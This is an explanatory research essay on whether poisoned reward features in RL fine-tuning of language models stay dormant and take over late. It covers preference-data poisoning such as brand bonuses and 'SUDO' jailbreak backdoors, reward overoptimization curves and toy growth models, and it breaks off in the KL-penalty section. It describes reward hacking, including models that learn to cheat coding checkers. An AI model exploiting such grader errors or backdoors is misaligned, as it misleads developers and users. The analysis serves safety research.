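# Do poisoned reward features take over once clean reward gains flatten in RL fine-tuning?

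## What is a poisoned reward feature, and what does late takeover claim?

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that suit people. A common tool for the second phase is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers actually want, which is hard to write down. The score can come from a program, such as one that runs tests on code, or from another language model that judges the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

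Anyone who can tamper with those choices can tamper with the reward. A poisoned reward feature is a property of a response, or of a prompt and response together, that the proxy reward overvalues because someone corrupted its training data. For example, a marketing team might slip a few thousand comparisons into a public preference dataset, so that the resulting reward model gives extra points to any answer that praises Coca-Cola. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran roughly this attack in *Best-of-Venom*, with six targets that ranged from soft drinks and vaccines to refugees. The question here is when in training the policy starts to collect the extra points, and whether that timing is related to how much genuine improvement is still possible.

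### From preference pairs to a reward

The raw material is a list of triples: a prompt, the response that an annotator chose, and the response that the annotator rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard way to turn these into a score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference:

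P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

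The brand bonus fits into this formula easily. Write the poisoned reward as r = c + b·f, where c is the score that an uncorrupted reward model would give, f is 1 if the response praises the brand and 0 if not, and b is the bonus. (A real reward model is a neural network and need not be so tidy, but the simplification is a useful one.) The difference that enters the loss is then

[c(chosen) − c(rejected)] + b·[f(chosen) − f(rejected)]

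When neither response praises the brand, or both do, the second bracket is zero and b drops out, so the comparison doesn't affect b. The size of the bonus depends only on pairs in which exactly one response praises the brand, and an ordinary dataset has very few of those. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of all the pairs may therefore control nearly all the pairs that determine b.

The same cancellation makes the damage hard to see. Developers check a reward model on held-out comparisons, and if those rarely mention the brand, the bonus rarely affects the result. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000. To make them, they had a language model rewrite a good answer to mention the target in the desired tone, then labelled the rewrite as better than either the original rejected answer or a version with the opposite tone.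 A third type of pair labelled the rejected answer as better than the version with the wrong tone. Accuracy on clean pairs was 71.8 per cent with and without poison on the smaller dataset, and almost the same on the larger, at 72.7 against 72.6 per cent. They then compared the poisoned rewrites with the answers people had originally chosen, a pairing absent from the training data. The clean reward models scored the rewrite higher in 22 per cent of cases on the smaller dataset and 65 per cent on the larger, while the poisoned models did so in 88 and 90 per cent.

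### How the bonus reaches the policy

Once there is a reward, the developers optimize the policy against it. In the usual formulation the policy maximizes

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the learned reward is reliable, if at all, only on text similar to its training data. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models, who train against checkable answers, often turn the penalty off.

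The KL penalty may do little to restrain a single feature that is easy to add. Raising the share of responses with brand praise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent adds at least 1.6 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.1, that minimum gives a penalty of 0.16, while a two-point bonus for praise raises the average reward by 0.98. The change therefore improves the optimizer's objective as long as the praise does no harm to the rest of the answer.

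Three optimization procedures recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and compares each score with the one predicted by a second network, the value function. Responses that score above the prediction become more likely, and the others become less likely. PPO also clips the update, which means it stops pushing the probability of a piece of text once that probability has moved a set fraction from its old value in the desired direction. This limits how much one batch can change the policy.

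Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly the update pushes the policy toward or away from that response. Suppose a user asks what to serve at a picnic, and four sampled answers have clean scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Without poison, the best answer gets a push of +1.46 and the worst gets −1.10. If the worst answer also praises the brand and earns a two-point bonus, its push becomes +1.66 and the other three turn negative, including the best answer at −0.14. If none of the four had mentioned the brand, the bonus would not have affected the update, so the policy can learn from the bonus only when it samples a response that earns it.

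The third procedure is repeated rounds of best-of-n. In each round, the developers sample n responses per prompt, keep the one with the highest reward and fine-tune the policy on the winners. (Lambert reserves "best-of-n" for picking the top answer without training, and calls the training version rejection sampling.) Baumgärtner and colleagues used 32 samples per prompt and three rounds. If the bonus is so large that an answer with the brand always beats one without it, the winner contains the brand whenever at least one of the 32 samples does. If 1 per cent of responses contain the brand at the start, that happens for 28 per cent of prompts, and if 5 per cent do, for 81 per cent. These figures are upper bounds, since real bonuses are not always decisive, but they show how quickly selection can spread a feature that already appears in some responses.

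### Triggers, and errors nobody planted

The brand bonus is untriggered poison because it adds reward on ordinary prompts. Triggered poison adds reward only when a secret string or context is present. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who appends the word "SUDO" to some prompts and then labels the more harmful of two answers as better. In the notation above, f is 1 only if the prompt contains the word and the answer is harmful. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 still matched the human label on 74.5 per cent of clean test pairs, against 73.1 per cent for the unpoisoned model. With the trigger added to the same test prompts, agreement fell from 73.3 to 42.5 per cent. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, agreement on triggered prompts was 27.2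 per cent, and agreement on clean prompts still had not dropped.

This difference matters for questions of timing. A triggered bonus can shape the policy only through training prompts that contain the trigger, and Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in the RL stage. If developers use other prompts, the policy may never receive the bonus. A developer who checks only ordinary prompts may also see nothing unusual at any stage, however far the behaviour has spread on triggered ones. The feature would then look dormant whether or not clean reward gains were holding it back.

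Corruption can also target a whole area of judgement rather than one surface feature. *SAFER* (2025) flipped the labels on 0.5 to 5 per cent of preference pairs, selecting them with the help of a tool that identifies safety-related features inside the reward model. The resulting models became worse at judging safety, especially at 5 per cent, while their chat performance stayed roughly level.

Reward models can also go wrong without an attacker. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recount that language-model judges tend to overrate long answers, flattery and answers that include claims of their own quality. They write the judge's score as true quality plus a joint bias term plus noise, and point out that in practice the true quality is unobservable and the biases overlap. A planted error avoids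 these complications because the experimenter knows what the feature is and can count it. The two kinds of error may be no different for the optimizer, and Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their own poison as a reward-hacking shortcut that an adversary adds on purpose.

Planted errors could behave differently from accidental ones, though, because an attacker chooses the feature. The rewritten answers in *Best-of-Venom* were close in wording and meaning to good answers, so a policy could in principle learn to mention the brand and keep most of its quality. Accidental errors such as rewarding excessive length or empty self-praise might reduce quality sooner. Findings about accidental errors therefore apply to poisoned features only by inference.

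### The claim, in three parts

The idea of late takeover comes from a pattern seen in long training against an imperfect reward. The clean reward (the score from a grader without the error) often rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This can be read as two phases, one in which the policy improves at the task and a later one in which it exploits the grader's error once there is little left to improve. On this reading, a poisoned feature's prevalence, the share of the policy's sampled responses that show it, stays low until clean reward flattens (saturation), and then the feature takes over. Late takeover combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

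1. Dormancy: prevalence stays near its starting value for as long as clean reward is rising.
2. Late growth: prevalence rises substantially after saturation.
3. Causation: the growth happens because clean gains ran out. Had the task offered more room for honest improvement, the feature would have stayed rare for longer, and had the room run out earlier, the feature would have spread earlier.

The causal claim is the most interesting part of late takeover and the hardest to establish. The feature could lie dormant and grow late because it started out very rare and took a few hundred steps to become visible, regardless of progress on the task. Flattening could also be an effect of the feature's growth. If brand praise displaces useful content, clean reward may flatten because the feature is spreading, and the two events will again coincide on a plot.

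Late takeover is one of four accounts of what prevalence could do over a run, and the other three are its rivals.

| Account | While clean reward is rising | After clean reward flattens |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeover | Stays near its starting value | Grows, because of the flattening |
| Steady growth | Climbs from the first step | Keeps climbing on the same schedule |
| Immediate exploitation | Jumps to most responses within a few updates | Already near its ceiling |
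| No uptake | Stays near its starting value | Stays near its starting value |

By the best-of-n arithmetic, the policy should immediately exploit a common feature with a large bonus. A policy may also never adopt a poisoned feature. This happened with the planted error in two of the eight settings Wang and colleagues tried, and they suspect the error was too rare in the policy's output to be found in time. Steady growth is hard to tell apart from late takeover, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals from one in a thousand looks flat for a long time on a linear chart.

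A late onset does not establish late takeover either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. This definition suits the study's aim of forecasting when cheating becomes dominant, but a run that crosses the halfway line at step 300 may have been heading there since step 1. The study also found that the starting rate of cheating does not determine onset on its own, since a policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach one half.

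### What a decisive experiment would log

To test for late takeover, an experimenter needs to measure at least clean reward, proxy reward and prevalence at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one training step). Nobody seems to have published all three for a poisoned preference feature. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted mentions after the initial fine-tuning and after each of the three best-of-n rounds, for four data points in total.

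The nearest model for the record-keeping is the testbed of Wang and colleagues, who planted their errors directly in the reward. Their proxy reward is a clean judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detects the planted feature, and they track the two scores separately. Their stated measure of prevalence covers only outputs that score high under the proxy, so it can overstate how common the feature is. If 2 per cent of all outputs carry the feature and the bonus lifts every one of them into the top tenth, the measure would be 20 per cent. Because the proxy and clean rewards differ only by the bonus, the share of all outputs in which the detector fired can still be recovered by dividing the average gap between them by 0.5.

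If a poisoned feature appears in one in a thousand responses and the experimenter samples 256 responses per checkpoint, the count will be zero about three times in four. The feature will usually look dormant even if its prevalence has already doubled once or twice. Testing the dormancy claim takes thousands of samples per checkpoint, with prevalence plotted on a logarithmic axis. For triggered poison, the samples have to come from prompts that contain the trigger.

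A causal test has to change the point at which clean reward saturates while holding the bonus and the feature's starting rate fixed. For example, one policy could train on tasks it has nearly mastered and another on tasks where it has a lot of room to improve. If late takeover is right, the feature should spread sooner in the first policy. Each condition also needs a run without the bonus, to show where clean reward would have flattened anyway, and several repeats, because Deng and colleagues, who logged 325 runs across 33 training set-ups, found that onset varied from run to run even when the set-up was identical.

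## What do reward-overoptimization curves show?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the curves behind the idea of late takeover. It measures how the clean reward changes as a developer optimizes harder against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back 10 per cent of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

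They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, separately with PPO and with best-of-n, which involved no training on the winning responses. They ran PPO without a KL penalty because the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and clean reward in their tests. Its effect on the clean reward itself was much like that of stopping early. Under both methods the clean reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

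The horizontal axis of these curves is the KL divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For best-of-n it follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10. For PPO the researchers measured it, and found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grows roughly in step with training, and the formulas they fitted to the clean reward use d:

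- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in clean reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

### Where the peak falls

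The peak is the point at which the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak lies at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (One figure caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that distance the bracket in the formula, a − b·log d, equals b, which makes the height b times d.

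With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, clean reward peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, where the policy has gained 1.36 standard deviations. For any a and b, the gain returns to zero at e times the peak distance, which here is d = 7.39. A better reward model moves the peak outward. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning they could use the same value of a for all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.48 and raises the gain there to 1.79 standard deviations.

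The top of the curve is broad. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the policy has 85 per cent of its peak gain at half the distance at which gain peaks, and it stays within 5 per cent of the peak from 0.70 to 1.33 times that distance. Two researchers could therefore reasonably place saturation at training steps almost a factor of two apart. If a poisoned feature spreads between those steps, one would conclude that it spread before saturation and the other that it spread after.

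It is tempting to read the peak as the moment when exploitation starts. The formulas don't support that reading. Here is the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| d | KL (nats) | First term, a·d | Second term, b·d² | Clean reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 (peak) | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

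The loss in the second term grows from the start and cancels half of the first term by the peak, where a little more optimization adds as much loss as gain. This is calculated from a fitted formula and doesn't measure exploitation directly. The measurements agree with it in one respect, since the proxy score already exceeded the clean score early in RL, and by more than it did under best-of-n.

The fit is also weakest at the start of training, the part of the run that the dormancy claim is about. The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin.

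### Why ordinary noise doesn't make the clean reward fall

Suppose the proxy reward equals the clean reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. A response with a high proxy score is then partly good and partly lucky, and the expected clean reward of a response with proxy score s is

s × Var(clean) / (Var(clean) + Var(error))

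If the error has a third of the variance of the clean reward, each extra proxy point brings 0.75 points of clean reward, and if it has three times the variance, each brings 0.25. Clean reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than this kind of noise must cause the observed fall. They mainly suspected optimization that pushes the policy outside the range of text on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

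Normal distributions matter in this argument because they produce very few extreme values. Heavy-tailed error distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, occasionally produce enormous ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection against such errors. Their construction gives a small extra probability, about 1/t, to responses whose reward exceeds t. This raises the average reward by about one point, since 1/t times a reward of at least t is at least one.

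The KL divergence needed to raise average proxy reward by favoring responses that score above t depends on how rare those responses were to begin with. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.37 nats at t = 10 and 0.013 nats at t = 1,000. For a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, it is about 5 nats at t = 10 and 500 at t = 1,000. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from its starting point, and its clean reward need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues also modelled optimization as keeping only responses above a rising proxy threshold. If the error is independent of clean reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average clean reward ends up back where it started. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and clean reward has no upper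 limit, average clean reward grows without bound.

To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. So did a smaller reward model's scores on random strings of tokens, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with unusually high reward. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original and gain less than 0.03 points on average. They did not search every possible string, so an extreme response may still exist.

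If the tails are light, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality, and that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad. They give an example in which a little dependence is enough. The clean reward is normal, and the error is widely spread for middling responses and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a response with an extreme proxy score is almost certainly a middling one with a large positive error, so the clean reward drifts back to its average as the proxy is optimized further.

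When the proxy's error depends on the true goal, over-optimization can also push the goal below its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish over-optimization that is useless for the true goal from over-optimization that harms it, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal. Maximizing the proxy in that case drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value.

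### Is a planted bonus a heavy-tailed error?

A fixed bonus on a rare feature resembles a heavy-tailed error in that both concentrate a large reward on a few responses. The bonus is strictly light-tailed because its size is capped. Kwa and colleagues point out that no reward model with a limited input length can be strictly heavy-tailed, and they call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. In practice, then, the size of the bonus is what matters.

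Suppose a policy starts out praising Coca-Cola in one response in a thousand, and training raises its average reward by 0.1 points through more praise alone. If praise earns a two-point bonus, the policy has to praise the brand in 5.1 per cent of responses, which means a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the initial policy. With a 20-point bonus, 0.6 per cent is enough and the divergence is 0.006 nats. With 200 points, the divergence is 0.0001 nats. Only the last two resemble the catastrophic case. Preference training probably doesn't produce bonuses of that size, because a five-point lead already gives the preferred answer a 99.3 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, and widening the lead further barely reduces the loss. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models still ranked the poisoned rewrite below the original answer in 10 to 12 per cent of cases, so their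 bonus cannot always have outweighed everything else.

A fixed bonus also limits how far the clean reward can fall. If the proxy reward is the clean reward plus a bonus of b points for outputs with the feature, the clean reward can't fall more than b below its peak as long as the average proxy reward doesn't drop. It can fall by the full b only if the feature goes from appearing in no outputs to appearing in all of them. The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted have no such limit. A fall much larger than any plausible bonus would have to come from other errors.

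A poisoned feature could take over late in training without producing a hump in the clean reward curve. For example, a brand mention that hardly affects quality could spread to every response while the clean reward kept rising or stayed flat. Triggered poison of the kind Rando and Tramèr built rewards harmful answers that a clean grader would mark down, so it should lower the clean reward, but only on prompts that contain the trigger.

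### More data, and no reward model at all

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and got better clean reward with more data, but they couldn't find a simple rule for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain in clean reward grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

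The reasoning treats responses as random draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the data can support a gain of at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. A similar argument limits the gain from a KL budget of K nats to √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so the sensible KL budget grows with log M. In this model, if the proxy made the best possible use of the labels, the clean reward would level off but never fall.

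For the test, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets from 600 pairs upward. They located the peak for each proxy by sampling up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. Plain log M did about as well, at 99.0 per cent. The square root was clearly better in statistical terms only for the two larger proxies. With either formula, returns diminish fast. A 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40 per cent.

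Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy, without training a policy against the proxies or using human labels. The only label errors they tested were random, and the trend held even when 33.6 per cent of labels differed from the gold model's true preference. Random errors average out as the data grows, but a brand bonus may persist because ordinary comparisons rarely test it. A developer who collected ten times as much ordinary data and followed the log M rule would raise the KL budget by 2.3 nats. Moving brand praise from one response in a thousand to one in two takes about 2.8 nats, so collecting more ordinary data could give the policy more room to learn the poisoned behaviour.

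Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC for overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, at seven strengths of KL constraint. Since they had no gold model, they had GPT-4 compare the outputs with human-written summaries and used the win rate as the clean reward.

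The win rate again rose and then fell with KL divergence, and it often peaked early. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, particularly where the KL constraint was loose. At the stated batch size of 128, a quarter of a pass is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. IPO showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

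These runs also show that the shape of a curve is weak evidence of its cause. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well. Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require an overvalued feature: preference pairs cover a tiny part of all possible responses, and the training loss has many equally good solutions, some of which put high probability on responses outside the data.

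One of their measurements does concern a single feature, response length. They regressed the change in each response's log-probability on its length, and found that length explained more of the change in small models and under tight KL budgets. A simple feature accounted for a larger share of the policy's movement when the policy had moved little. Dormancy would suggest the opposite, although length is an accidental bias and much of the comparison is between runs with different budgets.

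### What the curves leave open

Each point on an overoptimization curve reflects the combined effect of all the reward model's errors and all the policy's genuine improvements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose a policy started apologizing in every response within its first 50 steps, which lowered quality by 0.2 points, while better answers raised it by one point. The clean reward would rise by 0.8 points, and the curve would look like steady progress. A later fall might come from different errors. A curve that rises and then falls therefore doesn't show whether the policy began exploiting a particular error only after the peak, was already exploiting it fully by then, or exploited it more and more throughout training.

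Averaging over prompts also hides variation. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The selected answer was a sponge with 10 samples (clean score 0.48), a tornado with 100 (−0.34), and a pothole with 30,000 (0.55). From 10 to 30,000 samples, the selected answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95. For this prompt the clean reward fell and then recovered, and the smooth hump appears only in the average over many prompts.

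In the best-of-n curves, clean reward rises and then falls as n increases, even though best-of-n doesn't train the policy. This hump comes from selecting more strongly among samples from a fixed policy, so it doesn't require a stage at which the policy has finished learning the task and starts exploiting the grader's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out conditions under which this kind of selection gives the clean reward a single turning point. Training may also delay the exploitation of grader errors, but a hump alone is not evidence of such a delay.

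Gao and colleagues also came close to testing the causal claim when they optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher clean reward and had less to gain, so under late takeover it should have exploited the reward model earlier. Instead, clean reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and clean reward was almost the same. This counts somewhat against the causal claim, but there were only two policy sizes, the reward model's errors were accidental rather than planted, and the larger policy's KL divergence grew more slowly per training step.

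Clean reward can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a model trained with GRPO on legal questions for 476 steps. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50 per cent at step 15, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45. Over the same steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 and a score for lawyerly style rose from 0.89 to 0.94. If accuracy improved at all before the decline, it did so within the first 15 steps. The sample is small, and the drop from 50 to 33 per cent is only 14 questions, but on a larger test set the final model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy.

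The errors in these experiments came from reward models that were too small, had too little data or were scoring unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues could reduce these errors by enlarging the reward model. There is no reason to expect a planted bonus to shrink in the same way, since a larger model should learn the poisoned pairs at least as well as the honest ones. The attacker also decides how common the feature is at the start, how much reward it adds and how much it lowers quality, and the fitted constants a and b don't separate these factors.

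## Can a poisoned feature look dormant while it grows from the first step?

A poisoned feature can look dormant while it grows from the first step, as a toy model with two features shows. The model's numbers are invented, but its training rule is standard. Each response is either good or bad, and it either praises Coca-Cola or doesn't. A good response earns a points, and praise earns b points whether the response is good or bad. (Here a and b are not the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted.) At the start, 20 per cent of responses are good and one in a thousand praises the brand, with praise equally rare among good and bad responses. I set a = 1 and b = 0.5 and assume that praise doesn't affect quality, so the average clean reward equals the share of good responses.

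### Steady growth that looks like a late takeover

Suppose the policy learns by the natural policy gradient. Ordinary gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average reward. The natural version rescales the step according to how much it changes the policy's output probabilities. Under this rule, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out, each option's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the accumulated result, which for a fixed reward per response is

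probability at time t = starting probability × e^(t × reward) / Z

Here t is the step size times the number of steps, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The reward is a sum, so e^(t × reward) is a product of one factor for quality and one for praise. To get the odds of praise, divide the probability of responses with praise by the probability of those without. Z cancels. So does the quality factor, because quality is distributed identically in the two groups. That leaves

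odds of praise at time t = (0.001 / 0.999) × e^(b·t)

The log-odds therefore start at −6.91 and rise at the constant rate b. Clean reward doesn't appear in the formula.

| Time t | Good responses | Responses with praise | Log-odds of praise | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.4% | −5.41 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 99% | 2.0% | −3.91 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 99.95% | 8.3% | −2.41 | 1.04 |
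| 12 | about 100% | 29% | −0.91 | 1.14 |
| 15 | about 100% | 64% | 0.59 | 1.32 |
| 18 | about 100% | 89% | 2.09 | 1.45 |

While praise is rare, it doubles about every 1.4 units of time, both before and after quality saturates, and by t = 6 it has multiplied twentyfold. But a plot of the second and third columns would look like late takeover, because quality reaches 99 per cent by about t = 6 while praise is still rare, and praise doesn't reach half of all responses until t = 13.8. The proxy reward also rises in two waves.

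Lowering a to 0.2 shows that saturation doesn't cause the takeover here. Quality improves five times more slowly and doesn't reach 99 per cent until t = 30, but praise still reaches half of responses at t = 13.8, when only 80 per cent of answers are good and that share is still rising. The same poison and bonus would now look like early exploitation, and the causal test would find that saturation has no effect on when the takeover happens.

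The toy model can also produce the rise and fall of clean reward seen in overoptimization curves. If praise lowers an answer's quality by 0.3 points but the poisoned reward model adds 0.8 for it, the net bonus is still 0.5, so the table's figures for good responses, praise and proxy reward don't change. Clean reward now peaks at 0.99 at about t = 6.8, when 3 per cent of responses contain praise, and falls to 0.71 by t = 20. The log-odds of praise rise at the same rate before and after that peak.

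EleutherAI recorded a rise of this kind in a different sort of training. For *reward hacking indicators*, its researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model directly on coding answers that cheat the checker, with no reinforcement learning, and measured how often it cheated on other problems at successive checkpoints. The rate was 0.03 per cent at the first checkpoint tested, 1.1 per cent at checkpoint 25 and 61 per cent at checkpoint 228. The stretch up to checkpoint 25 looks flat on a linear chart, but the rate rose almost fortyfold over it. Four kinds of cheating never appeared before checkpoint 25, in about 4,000 samples per checkpoint, and ended at 44 per cent. Training had no clean reward that could flatten, so saturation can't explain the timing.

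### When rarity slows the growth

The natural gradient is a convenient idealization, and the ordinary gradient treats rare features much more harshly. Give each feature its own logit, a number that training adjusts and that equals the feature's log-odds. With p the share of responses that have the feature, ordinary gradient ascent moves the logit for praise at the rate b × p × (1 − p). At a prevalence of one in a thousand, that is about a thousandth of the rate under the natural gradient. The time to go from a starting share p₀ to one half is

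(1/b) × [2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) + (1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀)]

For p₀ = 0.1 per cent, this is about 1,013/b. For quality, which starts at 20 per cent, the same formula with a in place of b gives about 6.5/a.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality reaches 99 per cent at t = 115, when praise has risen only from 0.100 to 0.106 per cent. Praise passes 1 per cent at about t = 1,810 and one half at t = 2,026, so it stays below 1 per cent for nearly nine tenths of the time it takes to reach one half. This takeover looks far more dramatic than the one under the natural gradient, but saturation still plays no part, because the two logits move independently.

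Under the ordinary gradient, the growth curve of a rare feature bends upward on a logarithmic axis even if nothing has released the feature. The first doubling of praise takes about 1,000 units of time, the next about 500, and each later one roughly half as long as the one before until the feature is common. Plotting on a logarithmic axis is therefore a weaker safeguard against misreading the curve than it is under the natural gradient, where growth is a straight line while the feature is rare and an upward bend might show that something had released it.

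Using one logit per feature affects the result. Barzdukas and colleagues instead analyse a version in which every complete option has its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. That average includes clean reward, so in their version progress on the task can affect the growth of praise, in a direction that needs separate analysis.

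Language-model training follows neither the natural gradient nor the ordinary gradient exactly. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the company Prime Intellect, allows a rough comparison. It describes experiments in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model was secretly rewarded for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories at the start, reached half of them in 11 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 per cent, appeared in 47.7 per cent after 100 steps. When both rules are scaled to match "forgotten", the natural gradient predicts that "Tuesday" would reach half of stories in about 29 steps and the ordinary gradient predicts about 420, so the observed delay lies between the two.

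The comparison is crude because the baseline figures appear to be counts out of 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" would rest on a single occurrence. The forest prompt also lacked the checkable constraints that the researchers used to score the task elsewhere, so there was apparently little clean reward to saturate, yet "Tuesday" still took off late. In other runs, they found that a saturated task score made the hidden word take off earlier, an effect the toy model cannot produce.

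### Stopping early and penalizing KL divergence

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. For each response, set the derivative of the objective with respect to its probability to zero, with a constraint that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Rearranging gives

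log(final probability) = log(starting probability) + reward/β + constant

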